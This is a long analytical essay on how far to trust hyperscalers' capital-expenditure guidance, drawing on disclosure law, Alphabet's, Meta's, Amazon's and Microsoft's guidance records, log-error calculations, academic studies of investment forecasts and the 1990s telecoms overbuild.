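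A company can get this protection by identifying a statement as forward-looking and adding meaningful warnings about what could change the outcome. For a spoken forecast, the speaker can warn that results may differ materially and refer listeners to a document that describes the risks. Microsoft does both at the start of its calls. Even without a warning, a forecast is generally protected unless the person suing proves that the speaker knew it was false or misleading.

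This protection makes it safe to give an honest estimate that later proves badly wrong, but not to announce a plan that the speaker knows the company has dropped. It does not cover statements about the past or present, so a company is more exposed legally if "we spent $45.2 billion" is wrong than if "we expect to spend $50 billion" is. It also creates no duty to update a forecast, and Microsoft tells listeners that it accepts no such duty. A company that changed its plans in August could leave July's figure standing until its October call, so silence between calls is not evidence that guidance still holds.

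The other rule is Regulation FD, for "fair disclosure", which the Securities and Exchange Commission adopted in 2000. It applies when a company's senior officials, or staff who regularly deal with investors, give material non-public information to investment professionals or to shareholders likely to trade on it. The company must publish the information at the same time if the disclosure was deliberate, and within about a day if it was accidental. A finance chief who has decided on a capex figure for 2027 cannot legally share it with a favoured analyst before the company publishes it.

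Journalists and podcast hosts are not among the recipients that Regulation FD lists, so an executive does not break the rule just by answering a reporter's question. Companies are still cautious, because a host or someone else in the room may be an investor, and a podcast may not reach the market widely enough to count as public disclosure. Executives are safest repeating figures that the company has already published. When a hyperscaler's chief executive mentions a capex number in an interview, the forecaster should look for it in the latest earnings call before counting it as new evidence. If the number is new, the company may have published it in an 8-K.

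Executives of private companies can give figures that a listed American company's lawyers would stop, because Regulation FD does not apply to them. But private companies have no quarterly filings in which a listener could check those figures later. Regulation FD also does not apply to foreign companies that report under separate rules, such as the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC.

### Intentions and contracts

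Guidance describes an intention, which a company can change at no direct cost. Signed contracts are harder to get out of, and Alphabet's now total several times its annual capex. On its October call, Alphabet reported $924 billion of future purchase commitments and $152 billion of other obligations, including leases that had not yet begun.

*Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) breaks down the figures in the 10-Q. Data-centre and energy leases that have not started make up $130.5 billion of the $152 billion. The purchase commitments cover chips, servers, electricity and video rights, so only part of them will become capex. Alphabet also sells complete systems of its own AI chips, called TPUs, and records the parts for them as inventory instead of capex. The filing also reports $98.5 billion of guarantees for other companies' data centres and power equipment. Alphabet pays only if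 those companies fail to pay, so a forecaster should not count the guarantees as planned spending.

The contracts run past 2031. If Alphabet spread the $924 billion evenly from October 2026 to the end of 2031, it would spend about $176 billion a year, which is less than it plans to spend on capex in 2026. The total therefore does not prove that capex will grow. The spending will not be even, because buyers usually take delivery of chips within a year or two, while electricity contracts can last for decades. For a forecast of 2027, the part due within twelve months is much more useful than the total.

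Commitments can also sometimes be cancelled. In its annual report for 2023, Alphabet described its purchase commitments as mainly orders for technical infrastructure, plus the non-cancellable part of certain other agreements or the minimum fee for cancelling them. A buyer can sometimes delay or renegotiate an order, particularly if the supplier has other customers waiting. The commitments are best read as evidence that Alphabet would lose money by changing its plans, not as a minimum for its spending.

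On the July call, an analyst asked Hood what would happen if the industry overbuilt. She said that CPUs and GPUs have relatively short lead times, so if demand changes "you just slow down" those purchases. Short-lived assets of this kind made up roughly two thirds of Microsoft's capex in April to June. She said the company could also change the timing of much of its spending on land and buildings. An executive answering that question has good reason to stress flexibility, but her account is consistent with how Microsoft's capex is divided. It implies that Microsoft's guidance is much less firm beyond the lead time of a server order.

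Microsoft's leases look less flexible. At the end of June 2026, it had signed $329.1 billion of leases that had not yet begun, according to techstock01's *Microsoft*, which cites the annual report. They start between fiscal 2027 and fiscal 2033. In July the company lowered its capex guidance for 2026 by $15 billion, to little more than half the size of these commitments. The leases cover many years of rent, so they are of little help in estimating spending in 2027, but they are strong evidence that Microsoft expects to need far more space by the end of the decade. Someone who read only the guidance would have thought that Microsoft was becoming more cautious.

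### Reasons to guide low or high

Investors have recently given executives a reason to keep capex guidance low. When Alphabet raised its range in July 2026, its revenue had beaten consensus by 2.2% (Kataria, 2026, *Alphabet postQ*). Its shares still fell 7%, and Capital Brief (2026) reports that the selling accelerated after the finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, announced the increase. Meta's shares fell 8% in after-hours trading in October 2025, on the day it raised the bottom of its range and warned of larger growth in 2026. But both companies also gave investors other bad news, as Alphabet reported negative free cash flow and Meta said that its total expenses would grow faster.

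Three of the four companies raised their guidance during 2026, by 10–12%. This is consistent with executives deliberately starting low, but also with unexpected price rises, which is the explanation Amazon gave. Executives may also have a reason to start high. If every increase hurts the share price, a company could do better by announcing a high figure in January and never raising it.

Companies also have reasons to guide high. Cloud customers want to know that capacity will be available when they need it, and suppliers may give priority to a buyer with large plans. When Jassy presented Amazon's $220 billion figure, he warned that the company would not have enough capacity to meet demand in 2026, and probably not in 2027 either. In October Amazon paired its spending plans with a forecast that AWS could grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028. Both statements encourage investors to see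 high capex as a sign of demand instead of a cost.

A company is penalized less for spending less than it promised than for missing its profit forecast. Lower capex raises free cash flow, and the company can usually blame late deliveries, often truthfully. It can therefore more easily leave an ambitious figure in place until late in the year, as Alphabet and Meta may have done in October. Because companies have motives to guide too high as well as too low, motives are a poor basis for adjusting a forecast. The size and direction of a company's past errors are a better basis.

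## How far spending has departed from guidance

Between 2022 and 2025, actual capex differed from the midpoint of a company's first annual guidance by about 17% on average. That average comes from only five cases, four of them Meta's, because the other companies rarely gave a dollar total at the start of a year. In four cases, the company spent more than it first indicated. In the fifth, Meta in 2023, it spent 23% less.

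### The record from 2022 to 2025

The table lists each company's first guidance for each year, the main later guidance and actual spending. Meta's numbers come from its results releases. Alphabet's guidance comes from a news summary, TrendForce's *Hyperscalers Ramp Up Capex Amid AI Boom, Risks Lurk* (2025), and its 2025 spending comes from Alphabet's *2025 Q4 Earnings Call* (2026). Dashes mark years with no opening total to compare with actual spending.

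| Company | Year | First figure | Later figures | Spent | Against first midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 2022 | $29–34bn (October 2021) | $30–34bn, then $32–33bn (October) | $32.0bn | +2% |
| Meta | 2023 | $34–39bn (October 2022) | $34–37bn, $30–33bn, $27–30bn, $27–29bn | $28.1bn | −23% |
| Meta | 2024 | $30–35bn (October 2023) | $30–37bn (February) | $39.2bn | +21% |
| Meta | 2025 | $60–65bn (January) | $64–72bn (April), $66–72bn (July), $70–72bn (October) | $72.2bn | +16% |
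| Alphabet | 2022–2024 | No dollar total at the start of the year | – | – | – |
| Alphabet | 2025 | $75bn (February) | $85bn (July), $91–93bn (October) | $91.4bn | +22% |
| Amazon | 2022–2023 | No dollar total at the start of the year | – | – | – |
| Amazon | 2024 | No dollar total at the start of the year | $75bn (October) | $83.9bn, on a different definition | – |
| Amazon | 2025 | A quarterly rate instead of a total | About $118bn implied in the summer | – | – |
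| Microsoft | 2022–2025 | No total for the calendar year | – | – | – |

Amazon gave its 2024 figure in October, so it tests only how well a company can predict the last few months of its year. Fitzgerald compares the $75 billion Amazon forecast then with actual spending of $83.9 billion, which was 12% higher. Some of that gap may come from differing definitions, since Fitzgerald's more recent figures for Amazon include finance leases and Amazon's guidance does not.

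In 2025, Amazon described its second-quarter capex of $31.4 billion as "reasonably representative" of its quarterly spending for the rest of the year. Together with the first quarter's $24 billion, that implies about $118 billion for the year, compared with an earlier forecast that TrendForce gives as $100 billion. Amazon's plans were therefore rising along with Alphabet's and Meta's. The averages in this section leave Amazon out because both totals depend on how outsiders extrapolated a quarterly rate.

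The table leaves out Microsoft's $80 billion figure for AI infrastructure in 2025 because it covered only part of the company's capex. In July to September 2025, Microsoft spent $34.9 billion, against an estimate of $30 billion. In the same quarter of 2026, its spending was about 10% below its own guidance.

Using the wrong definition of capital expenditure can make spending above guidance look like a shortfall. Meta's last guidance range for 2025 was $70–72 billion, including principal payments on finance leases. Meta (2026) reported $72.2 billion on that definition, slightly above the range. The cash-flow statement in the same release shows $69.7 billion in purchases of property and equipment, so a forecaster who used that figure would conclude that Meta had spent less than it guided.

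### Measuring the error

To average these misses, it helps to express each one as a natural logarithm:

error = ln(actual spending ÷ midpoint of first guidance)

An error of zero means that the company spent exactly the midpoint. Small errors are close to percentages, so +0.05 means the company spent about 5% more than the midpoint. Because the errors are logarithmic, spending double the midpoint and spending half of it give errors of equal size, +0.69 and −0.69, whereas percentages would give +100% and −50%. With logarithms, the effects of successive revisions also add up to the total error.

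Alphabet spent $91.4 billion in 2025 against opening guidance of $75 billion, a log error of ln(91.4 ÷ 75), or +0.20. The July revision from $75 billion to $85 billion accounts for 0.13 of that error, and the October revision to $91–93 billion accounts for another 0.08. Actual spending was 0.01 below the October midpoint on the same log scale. TrendForce counts three upward revisions that year, but it includes the opening figure as the first.

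Meta's error for 2023 is ln(28.1 ÷ 36.5), or −0.26. The company cut its guidance range four times, and the table shows how far each midpoint was from the outcome.

| Date | Range for 2023 | Midpoint | Error of that midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | $34–39bn | $36.5bn | −0.26 |
| November 2022 | $34–37bn | $35.5bn | −0.23 |
| February 2023 | $30–33bn | $31.5bn | −0.11 |
| July 2023 | $27–30bn | $28.5bn | −0.01 |
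| October 2023 | $27–29bn | $28.0bn | 0.00 |

### The size of the errors

The five errors are +0.02, −0.26, +0.19, +0.14 and +0.20. Their average is +0.06, so companies spent on average about 6% more than they first indicated. The standard deviation is 0.19, about three times the average. The average absolute error is 0.16.

Meta's first ranges were much too narrow. Spending fell inside the range in 2022 and outside it in each of the next three years. The ranges for 2023 to 2025 were each $5 billion wide, and they would have had to be about four times as wide to cover all three outcomes.

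First guidance is still far more accurate than assuming that spending will match the previous year's. That assumption would have had a typical error of 0.43 in these five cases. It was more accurate than guidance only in 2023, when Meta forecast growth and then cut its spending by 12%.

The errors are larger when measured as growth rates. Alphabet's first guidance for 2025 implied that spending would grow 43% from $52.5 billion in 2024, but it grew 74%. Meta's first guidance implied growth of 59%, but its spending grew 84%.

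Most of the error disappears by July, as four of the five cases show.

| Company and year | First figure | July | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta 2022 | +0.02 | 0.00 | −0.01 |
| Meta 2023 | −0.26 | −0.01 | 0.00 |
| Meta 2025 | +0.14 | +0.05 | +0.02 |
| Alphabet 2025 | +0.20 | +0.07 | −0.01 |
| Average size | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

The improvement is uneven from quarter to quarter. Meta more than halved its 2025 error in April, while Alphabet did not change its figure until July. Meta's February ranges for 2023 and 2024 were only moderately more accurate than those it had given the October before, with the average error falling from 0.22 to 0.14.

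July and October guidance is accurate partly because half or three quarters of the year's spending has already happened. Spending in the remaining months can still differ from what was forecast. Alphabet's finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, warned in February 2026 that supply, component prices and the timing of payments can all move reported capex. Payment timing alone can have a large effect. Meta owed $7.1 billion for property and equipment at the end of 2024, up from $4.1 billion a year earlier (Meta, 2025). If its unpaid bills had stayed at the earlier level, its reported capex for 2024 would have been about 8% higher.

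### Meta's reversal in 2022 and 2023

Among the years covered here, Meta's planned spending increase for 2022 was its largest up to then in dollar terms. Meta spent $19.2 billion in 2021, according to its results for that year. Facebook's *Announces New Financial Reporting Segment Structure Beginning in Fourth Quarter 2021* (2021), released just before the company changed its name, gave a first range of $29–34 billion for 2022. Facebook called the range preliminary because it had not finished its budget, but actual spending was within 2% of the midpoint.

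Meta (2022) reported in October that its quarterly revenue had fallen 4% from a year earlier while its costs had risen 19%. Over the same period, its operating margin fell from 36% to 20%, capex rose from 16% of revenue to 34%, and free cash flow fell from $9.5 billion to $173 million. Meta had also borrowed $9.9 billion, after ending 2021 with no long-term debt.

In the same release, Meta guided to higher capex of $34–39 billion for 2023. The finance chief, David Wehner, told analysts that AI capacity was driving "substantially all" of the growth, as CFO Dive reported. But according to MBI Deep Dives' *Meta 3Q'22 Earnings Update*, executives also said on the call that they were evaluating the return on their AI investments, which would determine how much they invested after 2023, and that capex was a higher share of revenue than they expected it to be over the long term.

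Meta's share price bottomed out at $88.91 in early November, according to Morningstar. Meta trimmed its expense forecast in an outlook update that Trade The News dates to 9 November. It lowered the top of its capex range from $39 billion to $37 billion and kept the bottom at $34 billion. That month it also announced layoffs of about 11,000 employees. The capex change looked minor, since it lowered the midpoint by less than 3%.

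Meta (2023) made the large cut on 1 February 2023, lowering its range to $30–33 billion, entirely below the previous one. It had cancelled several data-centre projects, at a cost of $1.34 billion in abandoned assets, and was switching to a cheaper design that could handle both AI and other work. CNN (2023) reported that Meta's shares rose nearly 20% in after-hours trading, but the same announcement also included better sales than analysts expected and a $40 billion increase in share buybacks.

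Meta attributed the February cut to lower spending on construction. The evidence therefore did not support reducing an estimate of Meta's AI chips by the same percentage.

By July the range was $27–30 billion, and Meta finished the year at $28.1 billion, below the bottom of February's reduced range. The business had recovered by October 2023, when Meta (2023) reported revenue growth of 23%, an operating margin of 40% and quarterly free cash flow of $13.6 billion. Its first range for 2024 was $30–35 billion. In February 2024, Meta (2024) raised the top to $37 billion, citing its "evolving understanding" of how much AI capacity it would need, and it spent $39.2 billion that year. A forecast that treated the 2023 cut as a lasting change would have badly underestimated spending in 2024.

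Several warning signs were public before Meta first trimmed its budget. Revenue was falling, capex had doubled as a share of revenue, free cash flow had almost vanished, and executives described the spending as unusually high. The trim was another sign, because it showed that Meta was reconsidering the budget only two weeks after publishing it.

These signs are easy to pick out in hindsight, and we cannot estimate from one reversal how often they appear without a cut. The free cash flow sign has already appeared without a cut. Fitzgerald reports that Amazon, Alphabet and Meta all had negative free cash flow in July to September 2026. Over the previous twelve months, the combined free cash flow of those three and Microsoft was $62 billion, down 70% from a year earlier. None of those three lowered its 2026 guidance that October. Falling revenue is probably the more useful sign, since it removes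 both the money for new capacity and the reason to build it.

### How little five errors can prove

With only five cases, the average error of +0.06 is not clearly different from zero (95% confidence interval: −0.18 to +0.30). The companies may tend to set their initial guidance low, or they may have met more demand than they expected in 2024 and 2025.

If anything, the interval is too narrow, because it assumes that the errors are independent when they aren't. Alphabet and Meta both overshot their guidance by similar amounts in 2025, and Amazon was moving the same way. The three companies share suppliers and some customers, so a change in AI demand or component prices affects all of them. In the July 2026 earnings season, for example, Amazon and Alphabet both raised their guidance for the year, according to EMARKETER's *Big Tech's AI spending spree lives or dies on enterprise demand*.

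Correlation between companies' errors matters most for a combined forecast. Suppose four companies of equal size each have an error with a standard deviation of 0.19. If the errors were independent, they would partly cancel, and the error in the total would have a standard deviation of about 0.10. With a correlation of 0.8 between each pair, it would be about 0.18, so combining the companies would barely reduce the uncertainty.

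Most of the record also comes from one boom. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* puts combined spending at $159 billion in 2022, $154 billion in 2023, $241 billion in 2024 and $416 billion in 2025. The total fell only in 2023, which is also the only year in the sample with a negative error. A longer period with more downturns could easily have had a negative average error.

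### A correction for new guidance

A forecaster can still use the record, provided the corrected range is wide. The method is to multiply the midpoint of the guidance by a factor for the average past error, then set an interval from the spread of those errors. For an 80% interval, the calculation on the log scale is

average error ± t × standard deviation × √(1 + 1/n)

where n is the number of cases and t allows for the small sample (1.53 for five cases and 1.64 for four).

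| Date of the guidance | Multiply the midpoint by | 80% interval, as a multiple of the midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| First figure, October to February | 1.06 | 0.77 to 1.46 |
| July | 1.03 | 0.95 to 1.10 |
| October | 1.00 | 0.95 to 1.05 |

The October interval is based on judgement because the formula's range of only about 2.5% either way is hard to believe. Amazon apparently spent 12% more than its guidance in 2024, and Microsoft spent 10% less than its guidance in a single quarter of 2026.

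Suppose a company guides in February to $190–210 billion. The midpoint is $200 billion, the corrected estimate is $212 billion, and the 80% interval runs from about $153 billion to $292 billion. That interval is much wider than any range a company would publish. Its upper end is well beyond any overshoot in the record because the estimate is based on so few cases.

The 6% shift is an average of five cases, so Meta's reversal has a weight of one in five. Without it, the average shift would be 15%. A forecaster who sees a one in ten chance of such a reversal in the coming year should use about 10%. Estimating that chance is the main judgement in the correction, and a company's revenue and cash flow are better evidence for it than the wording of its guidance.

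The 2026 guidance can serve as a test because it was not used in the calculation. For Alphabet, Amazon and Meta, the October midpoints were 10–12% above the first midpoints. Raising the first midpoints by 6% would have cut that gap to about 4–6%. The test is only partial because 2026 is part of the same boom and the companies have not yet reported their final spending.

The October factor is unreliable when a company needs an unusually large rise in fourth-quarter spending to reach its guidance. In the four cases in the table of July and October errors, reaching the October midpoint required spending to rise by 2–19% from the third quarter to the fourth. In 2026, Alphabet needs a 33% rise and Meta needs a 55% rise. The past cases are a poor guide to rises that large, so the lower estimates from the remainder check, about $196 billion for Alphabet and $135 billion for Meta, remain better.

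The upward shift for first figures is also unsafe when revenue is falling, or when a company has just trimmed its range after a weak quarter. In October 2022 the shift would have moved the estimate for Meta from $36.5 billion to almost $39 billion, further from the $28.1 billion the company spent. In such cases, dropping the shift and keeping the full width of the interval is safer.

Companies may also change how they give guidance. In October 2023, Meta said it would start giving its first outlook with its fourth-quarter results, about three months later than before, which should make its first figures more accurate. Its first range for 2026 was $20 billion wide, compared with $5 billion for 2025. After two years of spending more than they forecast, executives may start with higher figures, and adjusting those figures upward would then count the same increase twice.

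Finally, the correction applies only to dollars spent in the year the guidance covers. When Meta (2025) raised its range in April 2025, it cited both extra data-centre investment and more expensive hardware, so part of that year's overshoot bought no additional computing capacity. The five cases also include no guidance for two or three years ahead, where errors are likely to be larger.

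## What research says about managers' investment forecasts

The hyperscalers' record has only five usable forecast errors, nearly all from one boom. Economists have larger samples, some going back to 1948, but these cover mostly ordinary companies, so some results may not hold for a few very rich companies competing with each other.

### Whether plans predict spending

For decades, a US government survey asked firms at the start of each year how much they planned to invest. Lamont (1999), in *Investment Plans and Stock Returns*, compared the answers with actual investment from 1948 to 1993. The plans explained more than three quarters of the variation in the yearly growth of total inflation-adjusted US investment. A forecast fitted to those plans would have had a typical error at most half that of a forecast that assumed average growth every year.

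A later survey gives a weaker result. Each quarter, Duke University asks chief financial officers (CFOs) by what percentage their companies' earnings and capital spending will change over the next twelve months. *Expectations and Investment* (Gennaioli, Ma and Shleifer, 2016) found a correlation of 0.78 between the planned growth in that survey and the actual growth of US business investment. At that correlation, using the plans to forecast growth reduces the typical error by a little under 40%.

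Neither result shows whether plans are too high or too low on average. The correlation would be perfect even if spending always grew by ten percentage points more than firms planned. These studies support starting from a company's guidance, but they can't confirm the 6% upward correction in the previous section.

Individual firms are harder to predict than the whole economy. Among the Duke firms that Gennaioli and colleagues could match to company accounts, the standard deviation was 23 percentage points for planned spending growth and 53 for actual yearly growth. In a national total, one firm's delay offsets another's overrun. This happens much less among five hyperscalers that share suppliers and customers.

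Companies can be expected to keep to their investment plans partly because changing them costs money. *Capital Budgeting, Uncertainty, and Misallocation* (Charoenwong, Kimura and colleagues, 2021) found that Japanese firms' capital budgets were partly flexible but costly to depart from, and that planned investment predicted actual investment better than expected sales did. A hyperscaler with a half-built data centre faces similar costs. It can slow its chip orders more easily, as Microsoft's finance chief pointed out in July 2026, so its plan is probably least firm for chips, which matter most to a compute forecast.

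### Profits and over-optimism

Gennaioli and colleagues also found that when CFOs expected earnings to grow by one percentage point more, actual investment over the next twelve months grew by about 0.6 points more. This held both for the economy as a whole and for individual firms.

Those earnings expectations were wrong in a predictable way. CFOs were too optimistic after profitable years and too pessimistic after bad ones. When the past year's earnings rose by one percentage point of assets, earnings growth over the next year slowed by about 12 points on average, but CFOs expected it to slow by only about 3. Gennaioli and colleagues compare this with research on shipping, where mistaken expectations led to boom-and-bust cycles.

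If hyperscalers behave the same way, they are most likely to plan too much spending after a run of very good results. They may then cut those plans a year or more later, when earnings disappoint. Meta's reversal in 2022 and 2023 fits this pattern. But a company that fears falling behind competitors more than overbuilding may keep spending through a bad year. In October 2026, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta all kept or raised their plans despite negative free cash flow.

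Lamont found that when total investment in a year differed from plan, the difference tended to follow current profits and had almost no relation to current share prices. This supports treating falling revenue or profit as a more serious warning than a falling share price.

### The accuracy of capex guidance

The surveys above are confidential or voluntary, and a CFO has little to gain by slanting an answer. Investors, suppliers and competitors all read public guidance, so a CFO may have more to gain by slanting it. *Managerial Learning from Analyst Feedback to Voluntary Capex Guidance* (Bae, Biddle and Park, 2022) covers 2,507 cases from 2009 to 2014 in which a US-listed company gave, in the first quarter of the year, a figure or range for its annual capex. The hyperscalers give their guidance at about the same point in the year, in January and February.

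The average miss, ignoring its direction, was 7.1% of the company's net property, plant and equipment at the start of the year. This can't be compared directly with the hyperscalers' average of about 17%, which is a percentage of capex. For a company with $100 billion of property and equipment, the average miss would be $7.1 billion, or 28% of capex if it planned to spend $25 billion that year and 14% if it planned to spend $50 billion. The two averages are equivalent when annual capex is about 42% of property and equipment. For companies that invest a smaller share than that, a 7.1% miss would be worse than the hyperscalers' average.

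To check what companies meant by capex, Bae and colleagues also compared the guidance with actual capex alone, and then with capex plus other kinds of spending. Adding research and development raised the average miss from 7.1% to 22%, and adding acquisitions raised it to 34.6%, so the companies evidently meant ordinary capex. In 50 randomly selected earnings calls, executives rarely mentioned assets acquired through leases. Forecasters can use the same comparison when a hyperscaler's definition of capex is unclear, if they have several years of guidance to test.

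The main reason to doubt that this accuracy carries over to hyperscalers is their scale. One of the paper's examples is guidance from Quest Diagnostics, a laboratory company that expected to spend about $250 million in 2013. Microsoft's cut to its guidance in October 2026, the smallest revision that year, was twenty times that amount. A company of Quest's size can usually buy what it has budgeted for, but a hyperscaler may order more than its suppliers can make. Hyperscalers are therefore more exposed to shortages, which lower reported capex, and to price rises, which raise it.

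The paper's main finding is that companies tended to spend more than their guidance when analysts' median forecast after the guidance was above the company's figure, and less when it was below. Bae and colleagues interpret this as managers learning from analysts. Both groups may have responded to the same news, although the effect was generally stronger for analysts with more forecasting expertise. A forecaster can use the gap between analysts' forecasts and guidance under either explanation, but it is usually small for the hyperscalers because analysts stay close to the companies' numbers.

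### Why executives' ranges are too narrow

The Duke survey also asks CFOs to predict the return on the S&P 500 over the next year. They give a central estimate, a low figure with a one-in-ten chance that the return will fall below it, and a high figure with a one-in-ten chance that the return will exceed it. If the CFOs judged their uncertainty correctly, 80% of outcomes would fall between the low and high figures.

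Ben-David, Graham and Harvey (2013), in *Managerial Miscalibration*, checked 13,346 of these forecasts from 2001 to 2011.

| Period | Below the range | Inside the range | Above the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| All quarters | 30.5% | 36.3% | 33.2% |
| Calm markets, June 2003 to November 2006 | 5.3% | 59.1% | 35.5% |
| Quarters with below-median expected volatility | 19.1% | 51.0% | 29.9% |
| Quarters with above-median expected volatility | 40.8% | 23.0% | 36.2% |

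The CFOs' average range was 14.5 percentage points wide. From 1950 to 2011, a range covering the middle 80% of yearly returns would have been 42.2 points, nearly three times as wide. CFOs at larger firms did only slightly better than those at smaller ones.

Ben-David and colleagues found that CFOs also gave very narrow ranges for the returns on their own companies' projects, even though they ought to forecast their own budgets better than the stock market, which they don't control and whose prediction isn't their job. Those who were most overconfident about the market tended to be overconfident about their projects too. There was some evidence that their companies invested more, but the data could not show that overconfidence was the cause.

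Experience improves CFOs' calibration only a little. *The Persistence of Miscalibration* (Boutros, Ben-David and colleagues, 2020) examines 14,800 forecasts made over twelve years by CFOs who answered the survey repeatedly. The CFOs' central estimates had no systematic bias. They widened their ranges after a miss, but the ranges remained far too narrow.

Meta likewise gave a much wider first range for 2026 after three misses in a row, but its planned spending had also doubled. As a share of the midpoint, the range was 14% wide for 2023, 15% for 2024, 8% for 2025 and 16% for 2026. The 2026 range was therefore proportionally about as wide as the 2023 and 2024 ranges, and actual spending fell outside both of those.

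Published ranges shouldn't all be multiplied by three, because companies don't attach a probability to them and have more control over their own orders than anyone has over the stock market. The correction in the previous section already accounts for overconfidence, since it bases its interval on past errors rather than the width of the published range. Widening that interval again would count overconfidence twice. The volatility result is more useful because it suggests that ranges are least reliable when conditions are changing fast, as memory prices did in 2026.

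### Do companies change their plans when the share price reacts?

Jayaraman and Wu (2020), in *Should I stay or should I grow?*, studied capex forecasts by US companies from 2003 to 2015. Companies tended to raise that year's capex if their shares rose after the forecast and to cut it if their shares fell. This pattern appeared only when the announcement encouraged trading by well-informed investors. Companies that made these adjustments also tended to perform better later, which suggests that their managers had learned something useful from the share price.

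Bae and colleagues object that managers can't tell from a share-price move which way to adjust. In their example, investors expect a company to guide to capex of 90 but think 100 would be best for its value. The shares rise if the guidance is closer to 100 than 90 is, and fall if it is further away in either direction.

| Guidance | Shares | Change that would add value |
|---|---|---|
| Below 90 | Fall | Spend more |
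| Between 90 and 100 | Rise | Spend more |
| Slightly above 100 | Rise | Spend less |
| Far above 100 | Fall | Spend less |

A fall in the share price can therefore mean that the plan is either too small or too large. Investors' reaction to the plan is also hard to separate from their reaction to earnings, because companies gave 72% of the capex guidance in Bae and colleagues' sample together with their earnings.

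Hyperscalers' shares have fallen after increases in spending, so it is usually clear that investors want them to spend less. The companies have not responded as the study would predict. Alphabet kept its raised range in October 2026 even though its shares fell in July, and Meta guided to far higher spending three months after its shares fell in October 2025. Meta did cut its plans after its shares collapsed in 2022, but its revenue was also falling. On this evidence, a one-day fall in a company's shares is not a reason to lower a forecast of its spending.

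A long decline in share prices across the industry would be more informative. In Lamont's data, industries tended to invest more than planned when their share prices rose and less when they fell.

### When companies choose to give guidance

Capex guidance is voluntary, so the companies that publish it at any given time are not a random sample. *Investment Opportunities, Market Feedback, and Voluntary Disclosure* reports that during the US shale oil boom, oil and gas companies issued more capex forecasts and fewer earnings forecasts than before, relative to companies in other industries. Capex guidance has also expanded during the AI boom. Alphabet did not forecast a dollar total for capex at the start of a year until 2025, and Microsoft did not forecast one for a calendar year until 2026.

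*Refinancing Risk and Disclosure of Corporate Investment* reports that when companies faced more risk in refinancing their debts, they became less likely to publish capex forecasts and published them less often. It tests the explanation that managers prefer not to announce cuts. If so, a record built from published guidance will miss some of the worst years. A company that stops publishing capex forecasts has probably become more likely to cut spending, especially if it depends on borrowing. This matters more for indebted neoclouds than for Alphabet or Microsoft.

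Companies also read each other's guidance. *Peers' Disclosure of Investment Plans and Market Feedback to Managers* (2024) finds that managers learn more about investment opportunities from share prices when similar companies publish their capex plans. The result doesn't show that rivals copy each other, but it is another reason not to treat capex increases at five competitors that report within weeks of one another as five independent signs of demand.

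### Reading earnings calls by machine

Most companies never give a capex figure, but their executives still talk about investment. Jha, Qian and colleagues (2023), in *ChatGPT and Corporate Policies*, used ChatGPT to score the transcript of each earnings call on how the managers expected capex to change. The first version of the study covered about 75,000 calls by nearly 3,900 companies between 2006 and 2020.

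The score correlated strongly with CFOs' survey answers. It also predicted capex up to nine quarters ahead, even after the researchers accounted for other predictors such as Tobin's q, the ratio of a company's market value to the cost of replacing its assets. That is further ahead than the twelve months the Duke survey covers, and it is the best evidence here that earnings calls contain information about the year after next.

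Such a score adds little to forecasts for the hyperscalers. It measures direction and strength, but forecasters already know that these companies all plan to spend more. It can't distinguish a 2027 budget of $250 billion from one of $300 billion if both companies call the increase significant. The method is more promising for the many smaller companies that supply or rent out AI hardware, because nobody has time to read all their earnings calls and few of their executives give a number.

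Anyone who builds a similar score should test it on calls held after the model's training data ends. Otherwise, the model may recognise the company and repeat information about its later spending from the training data instead of predicting it from the call. They should also check the score by hand for errors that people make with the same transcripts, such as mistaking a fiscal year for a calendar year.

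### The telecoms boom

In the late 1990s, a whole industry relied on a false claim about demand. A US Commerce Department paper of April 1998 reported an estimate by UUNET, one of the largest internet backbone companies, that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, which would mean more than twelvefold growth in a year. Odlyzko found in *Internet growth* that traffic was only roughly doubling each year.

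Traffic that doubles every 100 days grows about 158-fold over two years, compared with fourfold at the actual rate. A network planned on the popular figure would have had about 40 times the capacity it needed.

Odlyzko (2010), in a message to a network operators' mailing list, traced how the claim reached the government. The Commerce Department cited a paper by the software company Inktomi, which attributed the figure to Mike O'Dell of UUNET. In another message, Odlyzko explained that O'Dell and his colleague John Sidgmore had mostly been talking about capacity, not traffic, and only about UUNET's own network. Their statement was then repeated as a claim about traffic on all networks.

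By 2000 both *Business Week* and Reed Hundt, a former head of the US communications regulator, had published versions of the claim. Odlyzko notes in *Internet growth myths* that nobody produced hard data to support it. He concluded that the industry had laid far too much fibre and that traffic would take a long time to fill it.

Similarly, executives at several hyperscalers say that demand for AI compute exceeds what they can supply, and outsiders can't easily check this. An AI developer that needs one gigawatt may ask three cloud companies for it, and each can then truthfully report unmet demand. Adding up their shortages would count the same gigawatt three times. People also treat announcements of planned capacity as measurements of use, the same confusion that Odlyzko found at UUNET.

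The evidence for AI demand is much better, however. Microsoft reported that revenue from its Azure cloud business grew 48% in the year to July–September 2026, and customers paid for that computing. Revenue is still incomplete evidence, because several hyperscalers depend on OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent nearly all their compute. If either developer cut back, sales would fall at more than one company at once.

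Odlyzko measured traffic, not the carriers' budgets, so his work gives no error rate to compare with the hyperscalers' 17%. It is more useful for forecasting how spending will change over several years than for estimating next year's total. Even if demand has been overstated, a company will probably carry out most of its plan for the next few quarters because it has already placed orders and signed construction contracts. A forecast for two or three years ahead should include a case in which all the hyperscalers cut spending together. The chips already installed would keep running in that case, so growth in the stock of compute would slow well before the stock began to shrink.

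## Weighing what executives say in interviews

Hyperscalers rarely give capex figures beyond the current year, so forecasts for two or three years ahead often rely on what executives say on podcasts, on television and at public events. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, gave one of the best-known figures, $600 billion, at a White House dinner in September 2025.

*Remarks Prior to a Dinner for Technology Business Leaders* (2025), a transcript published by the American Presidency Project, records President Trump asking several executives how much they were investing in the US. No two of them used the same period. Satya Nadella of Microsoft gave a yearly figure of "around $75 to $80 billion", Sundar Pichai of Google gave $250 billion for the next two years, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta gave a figure that ran through 2028, and Tim Cook of Apple gave $600 billion with no period. Nobody defined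 "investing" either, so a forecaster can't rank the four figures or add them up. Capex guidance, by contrast, has a definition that the company either keeps or openly changes.

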